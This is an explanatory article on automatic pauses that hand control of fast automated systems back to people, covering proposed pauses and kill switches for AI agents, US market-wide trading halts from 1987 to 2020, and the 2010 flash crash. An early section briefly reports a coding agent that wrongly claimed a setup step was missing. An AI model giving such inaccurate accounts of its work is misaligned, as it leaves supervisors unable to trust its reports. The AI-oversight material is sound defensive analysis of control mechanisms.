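# Circuit breakers and automatic pauses that return control of automated systems to people

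## What an automatic pause is and what it must do in time

An automatic pause is a rule that stops or slows an automated system when a measured quantity crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person to act. It is commonly called a circuit breaker, a term from electrical engineering. Power grids and nuclear reactors have such pauses, and US stock exchanges adopted them after the crash of 1987. Researchers now propose them for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves using tools such as a browser or a trading account. In all these settings, the system works faster than people can follow, and the pause should give people time to look, decide and restart it. "Circuit breakers" is also the name of a different method, from 2024, for interrupting harmful outputs inside a language model.

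### The parts of a pause

OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, defines a low-voltage circuit breaker as a device that people can open and close by hand and that opens the circuit automatically "on a predetermined overcurrent", without damage to itself. The trigger has two parts, the measured current and the predetermined limit, and the action is to disconnect the circuit. A fuse also disconnects the circuit, but it melts and somebody then has to replace it. A breaker is the better model for a pause because people can reset it.

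A household breaker stays open until someone closes it, so the rules about who may do that, and when, matter as much as the device. OSHA (2001) explained those rules in a letter to a consultant. Nobody may re-energise the circuit by hand before establishing that this is safe. If employees can tell that only an overload tripped the breaker, an unqualified employee may reset it once, as long as this exposes nobody to live parts above 50 volts. OSHA forbids resetting it repeatedly, and if it trips again, a qualified person must examine and repair the circuit before anyone resets it.

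So a pause has a trigger, an action, a length, people who take over and a restart. The action varies most from field to field. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, describes trading venues that reject or constrain certain orders while other trading continues. For AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, recommend escalating responses, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. They add that the mechanism must sit outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with it, a condition that electrical engineers never need to specify.

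*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sketches a design with nearly all the parts of an automatic pause, for a future network of agents that trade with one another. A sudden rise in transactions or one group's grab for resources would trigger it. The first response would be local, such as higher transaction costs or a cap on how often particular agents may call a service. The last would be a halt to all non-essential activity. Each halt would send the anomaly for analysis, and full operation would resume only after a person or system had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The design doesn't specify how many minutes a halt should last.

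A pause can also end in a handover, when an automated system gives a task back to a person. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) starts from a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong path, although its own earlier search had located the file. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing, although the code it had inspected contained that step. A supervisor could take over after the first slip, check the agent's next claims more closely, or let it carry on. The paper treats this choice as a problem of how much checking is worthwhile and how readily control should pass back and forth. In its model, incidents can still happen after the handover, because the agent's suggestions still enter the work when a person directs it.

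### Kill switches and approvals

A kill switch shuts a system off completely, with no restart built in, and somebody has to decide to use it. When the security company CrowdStrike launched one for AI agents, Ariel Parnes of the rival firm Mitiga told Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it" (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). An automatic pause has a trigger that determines when to stop the system, though the trigger may work poorly.

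Legislators use the term more loosely. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models and cut off users. It would also have the government consider milder steps, such as throttling a model or moving its work to a backup system. These measures include much of the machinery of a pause, but they would start only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred and issued an order, not automatically when a measurement crossed a limit. A company could petition against the order within 48 hours and wait up to five days for an answer. The bill contains no procedure for restarting.

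A person could instead approve every action in advance. Bengio and colleagues consider this impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. They also report that Anthropic and Perplexity both warn of approval fatigue, in which users get so used to confirmation prompts that they approve without looking. The usual compromise is to require approval only for a few kinds of action, such as irreversible ones. An automatic pause lets ordinary actions proceed and interrupts only when something measurable goes wrong.

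### The two time conditions

For a pause to work, two inequalities have to hold:

- detection time + stopping time < time until serious harm
- length of the pause ≥ human decision time

Human decision time is the time people need to notice a problem, understand it, decide and act.

Engineers in the chemical and energy industries call the right-hand side of the first condition the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, gives the definition in the international standard IEC 61508-2: the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. EEMUA adds that the protection should be quick enough under worst-case conditions, so an average response time does not prove that the condition holds.

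Stopping time is easy to underestimate because it runs until the agent's effects stop, which may be well after the agent itself stops. In *AI's kill switch*, Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Halting the agent may not cancel the payment, and it will not correct customer records that the agent has already changed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that kill switches and rollbacks may both be ineffective against agents that act in novel situations or take irreversible actions.

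A pause that lasts until somebody lifts it always meets the second condition, but it keeps everything waiting until then. A pause of fixed length relies on a guess about how fast people will think. If leaving the system stopped slowly creates a danger of its own, either kind of pause has a maximum length as well as a minimum, and the minimum may be longer than the maximum.

Suppose a company's agents together take 600 actions a minute and can be stopped instantly. A fault makes every action wrong, and the trigger fires after 50 abnormal actions, five seconds after the fault begins. An alarm sounds at the same moment, and the staff then need ten minutes to understand the fault.

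| Arrangement | Faulty actions before the staff understand |
|---|---|
| Alarm, but no pause | 6,050 |
| Pause of ten minutes or more | 50 |
| Three-minute pause, trigger off after the restart | 4,250 |
| Three-minute pause, trigger on after the restart | 200 |

Without a pause, the agents take another 6,000 actions while the staff work. A three-minute pause ends seven minutes before the diagnosis is finished, and the agents take 4,200 more faulty actions in that time if nothing stops them again. If the trigger stays on, it fires again five seconds after each restart, and the agents take four bursts of 50 faulty actions. That is far better, but the system keeps restarting before anyone understands the fault, which OSHA prohibits for wiring. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for economies of AI agents, requires a full stop and a call to human adjudicators after more than three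 freezes within 20 minutes. In the example, the fourth trip, after nine minutes and 20 seconds, would trigger that full stop.

In every row, 50 actions happen before the first trip. The first condition is easily met if these are draft emails, but if they are large payments, the harm may be complete before the pause begins. A partial fault takes longer to detect. If only one action in 20 is abnormal, the agents take 1,000 actions over 100 seconds before they reach the limit of 50. A person who took five seconds to approve each action could clear 12 a minute, so approving the agents' 600 actions a minute would occupy 50 people.

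### False trips and missed trips

A false trip is an unneeded pause, and a missed trip is a failure to pause when people needed it. For a given measurement, lowering the limit produces more false trips and fewer missed ones, and raising it does the reverse.

*AgentCity* puts a number on one side of this. It compares an agent's output with the agent's own last 20 completed tasks and sets the limit at two standard deviations. If normal outputs follow a bell curve, that means accepting false trips at a rate of about 2.28 per cent. The adjudicators can tighten the limit to 1.5 standard deviations or loosen it to three. The missed-trip rate depends on how far faulty outputs lie from normal ones, and designers seldom know that in advance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that faulty outputs lie three standard deviations above normal on average, with the same spread:

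| Limit (standard deviations) | Normal outputs that trip | Faulty outputs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% |

Even the middle row's limit of two standard deviations produces mostly false trips when faults are rare. If one output in a thousand is faulty, 10,000 outputs contain ten faults. The limit catches about eight of them but also trips on some 228 normal outputs, so roughly one trip in 28 comes from a real fault. False trips can also add up. If *AgentCity*'s check ran once per task, a group of agents that completed 200 normal tasks in 20 minutes would trigger four or five false freezes on average, enough to halt the whole mission.

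People who see mostly false trips stop trusting the pause. The security company Check Point, cited in ETN's article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, says a needless stop can leave a software migration or a customer's request half finished, and controls that interrupt too readily may lead users to work around them. Check Point has a commercial interest in this warning, because it sells an alternative that blocks the dangerous step and offers the agent a safe one. Its account is still plausible, and it implies that a very low limit can lead to missed trips because somebody has switched the pause off.

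Two changes can ease the trade-off between false trips and missed faults. A graded response makes each false trip less disruptive, because a low limit only slows the system and a higher one stops it. A measurement that better separates normal from faulty behaviour reduces both errors. Measurements can still miss some faults, however. Comparing an agent with its last 20 tasks will catch a sudden change, but if the agent drifts slowly, the baseline shifts too and the agent may never cross the limit.

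### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a stock exchange, a reactor and a group of AI agents:

1. **Did it fire in time?** This is the first time condition, and it covers missed trips as well as late ones.
2. **Was the stopped state safe?** A safe state is one in which the stopped system does no further harm while people decide. IT Brew, in *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, points out that shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services that rely on it.
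3. **Did it reach every connected system?** A pause in one place may leave other systems working on earlier instructions, or push activity somewhere that has no pause. The question becomes harder if many AI systems fail together in a crisis.
4. **Could people understand enough before it ended?** The second time condition sets a minimum length, but length alone is not enough. People also need records they can read and the authority to act on them.
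5. **Was the restart orderly?** Ten minutes' stop in the invented example leaves up to 6,000 actions waiting. If the agents release them all at once, the restart may set off the trigger again with no fault present.

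## US market-wide trading halts from the 1987 crash to March 2020

A market-wide halt stops trading in all US shares when a share index falls by a set amount. US exchanges adopted the first such rule in 1988, and by the end of 2020 such rules had stopped trading on five days, one in October 1997 and four in March 2020. Regulators and exchanges examined each of those days closely, so the record is detailed.

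### The crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. The largest one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8 per cent. President Reagan appointed a commission under the investment banker Nicholas Brady, which blamed much of the speed of the fall on investors selling regardless of price (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). Some large investors used portfolio insurance, which limits losses by selling shares or index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) as prices fall. Other institutions guessed that these sales were coming and sold first, which lowered prices and set off more insurance selling. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to $2.8 billion more. Portfolio insurers had assumed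 that they could always sell quickly. The commission called this an "illusion of liquidity", because the market could not absorb all their sales at once.

The following day, heavy selling stopped trading in one share after another, with no plan for when any of them would reopen. The Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998) describes how the options and futures exchanges in Chicago suspended their own contracts at one point because more than 20 per cent of the underlying shares were not trading, even though the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was officially open. The Federal Reserve's payment system also had delays. Banks hesitated to lend because they could not tell whether the clearing houses, which guarantee each trade, were solvent. Nobody defaulted and prices recovered that afternoon, but the markets had come close to shutting down piece by piece, which gave regulators a new worry.

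The commission concluded that the markets would have halts in a crisis anyway and should plan them. It warned of "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure" (quoted in President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1998). In May 1988 the Working Group, which consists of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, put numbers to the commission's general recommendation. It proposed a one-hour halt in shares, options and futures if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous close, then about 12 per cent, and a two-hour halt if it fell 400 points, about 20 per cent. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that "hopefully, we won't see a circuit breaker trigger", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. The exchanges adopted the proposal that October.

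Regulators wanted an orderly stop in trading instead of a disorderly one, with time for payments and order systems to catch up and for investors to learn what had happened. They did not expect a halt to keep prices from reaching a new level.

### The economic case and the objections

Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, who had both worked on the Brady commission's staff, gave a theoretical justification for halts in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991). Their argument starts from the two ordinary ways of placing an order. A market order trades at whatever price is available when it arrives, and a limit order trades only at a stated price or better. The choice between them matters little in a calm market, but neither lets a trader make an order depend on everything the other orders would reveal.

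Suppose a pension fund thinks a share is a bargain at its last reported price of $80. A market order may execute at $90 if the price has since risen, while a limit order at $80 may execute only because worse news has arrived and other buyers have withdrawn. The fund can't make its order depend on whether the day's other orders suggest that $80 is reasonable. Heavy enough trading makes these risks so large that buyers who would have steadied the price stay away. In Greenwald and Stein's models, a big enough surge in volume then pushes prices far from the level at which fully informed buyers and sellers would trade.

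A halt can help because it ends with a reopening auction, in which the exchange collects orders for some minutes, publishes the imbalance between buy and sell orders, and then matches as many shares as it can at a single price. A buyer such as a pension fund can therefore see how much selling there is before it commits.

Opponents reply that prices carry information only while people trade. The Chicago Fed argued that, outside extreme cases, limits on price changes obstruct price discovery (the process by which trading reveals what investors think a share is worth) and keep investors from managing their risks. A seller who needs cash, or who must offset a loss elsewhere, has to wait until the market reopens. Sellers who foresee this may sell early, which can speed up the fall to the limit (the magnet effect). Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled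 investors who trade to share risk and found that a halt rule tends to lower the share price, raise volatility and make a halt more likely. The economist Robert Shiller doubted from the outset that halts addressed the cause of the crash. According to the Kansas City Fed's 1988 summary of his view, futures and portfolio insurance probably did not play a fundamental part in the crash, so restricting them would probably achieve nothing or even do harm.

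One small stock market already had trading halts in October 1987, and the evidence from it gives some support to both advocates and critics of halts. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) found that the halts reduced the initial loss and the imbalance of orders at the next day's opening, but had no effect on the long-run response of prices. If that holds more widely, halts soften a fall without changing where prices end up. The regulators of 1988 claimed no more than that. Whether this benefit justifies an hour without trading depends on what people do during that hour.

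### 27 October 1997

The US rule first halted trading in October 1997, nine years after its adoption, on a day when hardly any traders saw a need for it. Share prices had risen a great deal since 1988, but the limits had stayed at 250 and 400 points until early 1997, when the exchanges raised them to 350 and 550. The President's Working Group had expected quarterly reviews to keep the limits near 12 and 20 per cent. By October, a 350-point fall in the Dow was only 4.54 per cent. A 12 per cent limit would have been about 926 points, and the Dow lost 554 that day, so the original design would not have halted trading.

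*Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, reconstructs the afternoon of October 27. Worries about turmoil in Asian markets had pushed prices down. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the first limit, then recovered about 70 points. It reached the limit at 2:36, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. Shares began trading again at 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow had fallen another 200 points and reached the second limit, which required a one-hour halt. Because the market normally closed at 4:00, trading ended for the day.

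SEC staff interviewed the busiest brokers and fund companies about the first halt. Most had just waited for it to end, though a few had checked whether their orders had gone through. None reported a shortage of cash, and most didn't find the time useful for assessing the market. All thought the limit was too low. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff saw little sign of the shortage of buyers that might have forced unplanned closures. They called the halt benign but of little use. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, drawing on the SEC's data, called it an unnecessary interruption.

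After the reopening, shares in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, fell by 0.10 per cent a minute, compared with 0.03 per cent before the first halt. The effective spread, a measure of what it costs to trade immediately, rose from 12.9 to 18.1 cents a share. Nearly every firm that the SEC staff interviewed said that the second halt had become virtually inevitable, as investors realised that it would close the market for the night. The staff agreed that the limit may have drawn prices towards it, but noted that the fall had not accelerated steadily and that a single afternoon could not prove the effect. One firm lost more than $1 million because it could not close an options position before the early finish. Such losses could have been far larger on a day when many options expired.

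Some of the selling that afternoon came from computer models that traded baskets of shares. The firms using them told the staff that the models did not account for a possible halt, and that nobody could change them to do so in time. The programs did not rush to sell before the limit, but they could not prepare for the halt either.

Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, reconstructed the waiting limit orders for 100 NYSE shares to see what buyers and sellers did during those 30 minutes, and compared them with two calmer periods earlier that year. More traders used the halt to cancel limit orders than to place new ones, although Greenwald and Stein's argument suggests that buyers would come back. The market was also thinner from the reopening until the close. The cancelled orders stood much further from current prices than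 the new ones, so some of this was probably tidying up. The larger loss of orders came the next day, when traders were slow to replace those that had expired overnight. NYSE specialists, the dealers who had a duty to keep trading going in particular shares, kept spreads narrow with help from floor brokers. The Dow fell a further 2.6 per cent that morning and then closed up 4.7 per cent.

This is only weak evidence against the hopeful account of halts, because that account concerns surges of trading that overwhelm a market, and the market on 27 October was still working when the rule stopped it. Both halts look like false trips, and the one that closed the market early did the harm.

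### The rule since 2012

In April 1998 the exchanges replaced limits set in fixed points with falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow, which the NYSE converted into points every quarter. A 10 per cent fall late in the afternoon no longer stopped trading. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes without reaching the first limit. The exchanges then lowered the limits in rules that the SEC approved in 2012.

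| Adopted | Index | First limit | Second limit | Third limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 points (12%): 1 hour | 400 points (19%): 2 hours | none |
| 1996 | Dow | 250 points (4.5%): 30 minutes | 400 points (7%): 1 hour | none |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 points (5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%): 1 hour | none |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%: up to 1 hour | 20%: up to 2 hours, or rest of day | 30%: rest of day |
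| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of day |

The first three rows give the percentages that applied when the exchanges proposed or adopted each rule. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which comes from the exchanges and not from the President's group of the same name, describes how the 2012 version works. Every morning a shared data service calculates the three limits from the previous day's close. It receives the value of the S&P 500 every second from 9:30 a.m., when regular trading begins. If the index is down 7 per cent, the service sends a message and the exchanges halt all shares and share options for 15 minutes. The same happens at 13 per cent. From 3:25 p.m. neither limit stops trading, so that the day can end with a normal close. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day whenever it occurs.

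The 7 and 13 per cent limits can each halt trading only once a day. After the first halt, the index can fall from 7 to nearly 13 per cent below the previous close without another market-wide halt. This rule prevents repeated halts at the same level, but it leaves the market less protected after the first restart than it was at the opening.

Today's percentage thresholds, applied to the Dow, would have closed the market on 19 October 1987 and probably left it open on 27 October 1997, when the index did not fall 7 per cent until around 3:30 p.m. Both outcomes seem right. The length of the halt is harder to defend on the evidence. It has shrunk from an hour to 15 minutes, and the case for the first cut, in 1996, rested on the progress that markets and brokers had made in handling large order imbalances. Faster computers shorten the time that systems need to catch up, but not obviously the time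 that a fund manager needs to understand the news and decide how to respond.

### Four halts in March 2020

All four halts came at the 7 per cent limit within eight trading days, as investors realised the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Over the weekend before the first halt, Saudi Arabia also announced plans to raise oil output, and oil prices collapsed. Falls are measured from the previous close, and times are Eastern.

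| Date | Halt began | Reopening auctions began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell to new lows after every halt, and on three of the four days it closed below the 7 per cent limit. On 16 March it came within a percentage point of triggering a second halt.

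Monday 16 March 2020 is the hardest case for the market-wide halt rule. The rule measures the fall from the previous close, so a drop caused by weekend news counts as soon as trading begins. The Federal Reserve had cut interest rates to nearly zero on the Sunday, and index futures had already fallen overnight as far as their own rules allowed. The S&P 500 was down 7 per cent one second after the open, before most of its shares had completed an opening auction on their main exchange. Trading stopped for 15 minutes, but it is not clear what that gave investors who had been watching the news since Sunday.

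The fall on 18 March was more like what the designers had in mind. Prices rose after the open, began to slide around 10:45 and reached the limit two hours later. Shares reopened fastest that day. The exchanges' group suggests three possible reasons: all the shares had already been trading, people had learned from the earlier halts, and the fall had been gradual.

The halts reached most of the connected markets, but at different speeds. On each day the NYSE opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses before the index reached the limit, and kept it open until every share was trading again. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time. The options exchanges halted some 900,000 series of contracts, but had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the four halts began. The Brady commission had concluded 32 years earlier that shares and futures were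 in effect one market, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where index futures trade, did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the automatic halt message. Its staff listened to the conference call and halted futures by hand about a minute after each breach. Some 4,400 contracts traded between the breaches and the halts, and those trades stood.

### Did the halts calm the market?

In September 2020 the SEC asked the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' own regulatory body, to study the four days. They formed the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu. The group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Although SEC staff chose many of the questions, the exchanges were evaluating their own rule,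 with help from large firms that trade under it. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to assess the evidence separately from the group's conclusion.

The study compared the four halt days with January 2020, before the turmoil, and with the other trading days between 24 February and 1 May. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The reopening auctions were smaller than ordinary opening auctions, but for the three morning halts, the combined volume of the opening and reopening auctions was close to the January average. The group concluded that the halts had not made liquidity disappear. However, January was a quiet month. Before the open on the halt days, trading in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, ran at roughly five to nine times its January volume. Because demand to trade was so much higher on those days, auction volume near the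 January average is weaker evidence for the group's conclusion than it first appears.

The main evidence that markets were calmer after the halts comes from quotes. The group measured how much the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved from one second to the next. These movements were large before the halts and shrank soon after trading reopened. In its conclusions, the group wrote that they settled near January levels, but in the report's more detailed discussion it claimed this only for exchange-traded products such as index funds. There it wrote that volatility in general settled at the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks, which is a much smaller improvement than a return to normal.

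Even the larger claim would not show that the halts calmed the market. The rule stops trading at the most volatile moments of the most volatile days, and calmer trading usually follows with or without a halt. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the open. The first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day, as the group says, so some of the decline in volatility would probably have happened anyway. A comparison with January or milder days in March cannot separate these effects from the effect of the halt.

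A fairer test would compare days on which the index fell slightly more than 7 per cent with days on which it fell slightly less. The study includes one near miss, on 11 March, when the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 per cent without reaching the limit. No other day since the exchanges introduced the current single-stock pauses had come so close without a halt, and one near miss and four halts are too few to estimate the effect of a halt.

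The March 2020 halts can also be read as evidence that the limit was too low and the halts came too early. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC had recommended raising the first limit to 10 per cent. With that limit and the same price movements, trading would have halted only on 16 March. After 9 March, several members of an industry task force already reviewing the rule questioned whether trading should stop minutes after the open. The task force considered starting the rule at 9:45 or using a higher limit for the first 15 minutes. It rejected both, because traders already knew the existing rule and because a future shock might arrive at 9:29, leaving them no night to prepare. The doubters changed their minds as more halts occurred. This is some evidence that the halts did no obvious damage, though people can get used to an interruption without benefiting from it.

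After trading resumed, many shares moved so sharply that single-stock pauses stopped them again, especially on 16 March. On the three days with morning halts, more of these pauses followed rises than falls, which suggests that some shares had reopened too low.

### Rehearsals and the link with futures

Market-wide halts occurred on only five days in three decades, which gives people little practice with them, so the industry runs tests. The shared data services hold four a year, and each exchange must join at least two. Participation was mostly optional for brokers until 2018, when the NYSE began to require designated firms to join one test a year. The exchanges' group recommended that every exchange adopt the same requirement, and that firms confirm they can process the halt and restart messages and then send orders as normal.

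Preparations for a 2019 test of the 20 per cent limit revealed two faults that no real halt had yet exposed. The exchanges had different plans for opening the next morning, and one of the data services would have rejected the official closing prices that the main exchanges sent during a halt. Funds need those prices to value their investors' holdings. The exchanges and the data service corrected both problems in March 2020. The trigger also had a weakness, because S&P Dow Jones Indices calculated the S&P 500 in three separate data centres but no independent organisation calculated it as a backup. The company said it intended to arrange one.

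The price limits on futures needed a larger change. They had been out of line with the limits on shares before. After 1998 futures could fall by at most 20 per cent in a day, while shares could fall by 30. The Chicago Fed gave the example of a trader whose losses on options were offset by gains on futures. If shares fell 30 per cent, futures would fall only 20, and the trader would have to find cash to cover the difference on the day when cash was scarcest. In March 2020 the mismatch occurred overnight. Futures could fall no more than 5 per cent before the stock market opened, and they reached that limit on 9, 12 and 16 March. Traders could not tell from the market's most heavily traded instrument whether shares were about to open down 5 per cent or 10, which illustrates the objection about price discovery.

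The CME changed its rules on 12 October 2020, setting the overnight limit at 7 per cent, the same as the first limit for shares. Index futures now reopen ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before shares do, so that investors preparing for the reopening auctions have a live price. This partly addresses the problem Greenwald and Stein described, in which buyers stay away because they cannot tell what they will pay. The exchanges' group cited this change when it decided to keep the 15-minute halt, though it had not tested whether 15 minutes was long enough.

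## The 2010 flash crash, its five-second pause and the single-stock pauses that followed

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices and index futures fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The fall was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but trading in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract traded only on the CME's electronic platform, paused automatically for five seconds at the bottom of the fall. The E-mini's price then rose. If the pause worked, it wasn't by giving people time to investigate, because five seconds is too short for that.

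### From 2:32 to 2:45

Investors were already worried about Greece on May 6, 2010, and the Dow was down about 1.5 per cent by 2 p.m., according to testimony later that month from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The standard account of the next hour is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its timeline at length.

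At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. It left the selling to a computer program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Such a program sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 trade and 2,700 after a minute in which 30,000 trade, even when the extra trading comes from people trying to leave the market. This rule in effect equated heavy trading with willing buyers, which is close to the mistake portfolio insurers had made in 1987.

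At first, fast trading firms, long-term investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets, bought futures. The arbitrageurs also sold index funds or the matching shares, which passed the selling on to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Long-term sellers as a group had sold about 80,000 net and long-term buyers had bought about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 unfilled buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

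CME Group, the CME's parent company, disputed how much the program was to blame. In a statement the day after the regulators' report, it said that the program's 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and that the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. Even if both figures are right, the program could have used up many of the willing buyers before 2:42, so that later selling by others drove prices down. Researchers have also argued about how aggressively the program sold. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a data company, Nanex, which claims that the program never placed orders that would trade immediately, and an academic study that found half of the program's orders did.

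### How Stop Logic works

A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. Investors use stop orders to limit losses, but when few buyers are waiting, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The CME built a function called Stop Logic to interrupt these chains.

Five days after the crash, Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME Group, described the end of the fall to Congress (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). At 2:45:27 the E-mini was trading just under 1,070 points. Several sellers took it down to 1,062, where a stop order to sell 150 contracts pushed it to 1,058.25. That triggered another 150-contract stop order, at 1,059, which took the price to 1,056. The last 12.75 points of the fall took about half a second and 1,100 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, so selling at that rate could have used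 them up in another half-second unless new buyers arrived. No person could have met the first time condition here.

Stop Logic met it in the following way:

1. The exchange's computer checks whether the stop orders set off by the latest price would trade outside a fixed range. For the E-mini the range was six points either way, or about 0.6 per cent.
2. If they would, the contract enters a "reserve state". Traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place, and the exchange refuses new market orders.
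3. After five seconds the computer runs the same auction that opens each trading day. It finds a single price, and continuous trading resumes from there. Other contracts had pauses of up to 20 seconds.

The trigger depends on how waiting stop orders would move the price, not on how far the price has already fallen. The E-mini could therefore lose 5 per cent in a few minutes without a pause, as it did on 6 May. An ordinary decline is unlikely to cause a false trip, but the pause may come very late. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) mention that the E-mini also paused several times under similar conditions during the financial crisis in autumn 2008.

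### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people blamed the crash on high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and hold each position only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues could check this because they had a record of the E-mini trades made during the main session each day from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each of more than 15,000 accounts.

The researchers used trading from only the three days before the crash to identify accounts that bought and sold all day but kept their holdings small. To qualify, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those days, end the day with a position averaging no more than 5 per cent of its volume, and stay close to that position during the day. The researchers labelled the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. The accounts kept these labels on 6 May, so their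 conduct in the crash could not influence the grouping.

The 16 accounts made about 34 per cent of all trades by volume before the crash and 29 per cent on the day, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The Market Makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the bottom, long-term sellers outsold long-term buyers by roughly 30,000 contracts. Most of those contracts ended up with Opportunistic Traders, a group that probably included many arbitrageurs. The busiest accounts could absorb only a small part of the selling, so the trading volume that the fund's program tracked was a poor guide to how much it could safely sell.

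Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. Market Makers usually bought as prices fell, but this pattern changed during the crash. High Frequency Traders tended to buy just as prices rose and sell just as they fell, and this pattern did not change significantly while the E-mini was collapsing. They were also good at trading just before the price moved. On the three calm days, they made 34 per cent of all purchases that filled a waiting sell order, but 58 per cent of the last 100 contracts bought this way before the price rose and 15 per cent of the first 100 after it. The researchers compare this to sniping at slower traders' out-of-date orders.

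Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. Their selling probably made the last seconds worse because so few buyers were left, but the evidence does not suggest that they started the fall or did anything unusual. The study supports the regulators' account but is not fully independent of it, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators had drawn on an early version of their analysis.

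### Who used the five seconds

According to the joint report, quoted by Drum (2010), selling pressure eased somewhat during the pause and buying interest increased. It is much harder to say whose orders these were, because Kirilenko and colleagues could see only completed trades, not orders entered and then cancelled, so even their data do not show what happened during the reserve state. Market Makers waited until after the pause to sell what they had bought on the way down. A slide presentation of the research, also called *The Flash Crash*, attributes the later rise to long-term buyers who "eventually stepped in".

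The orders that arrived within the five seconds must have come mostly from computers, or from people who had already decided what they would pay. A trader watching the screen might just have managed to cancel an order or enter a bid, but nobody could have found out why the price had dropped, asked a manager and acted on the answer. In that sense the pause did not return control to people. If it worked, it did so by letting buy orders gather and meet the waiting sell orders at one price. Without the pause, each sell order would have traded at whatever bid was left. The auction works this way after a pause of any length, as long as the orders have time to arrive.

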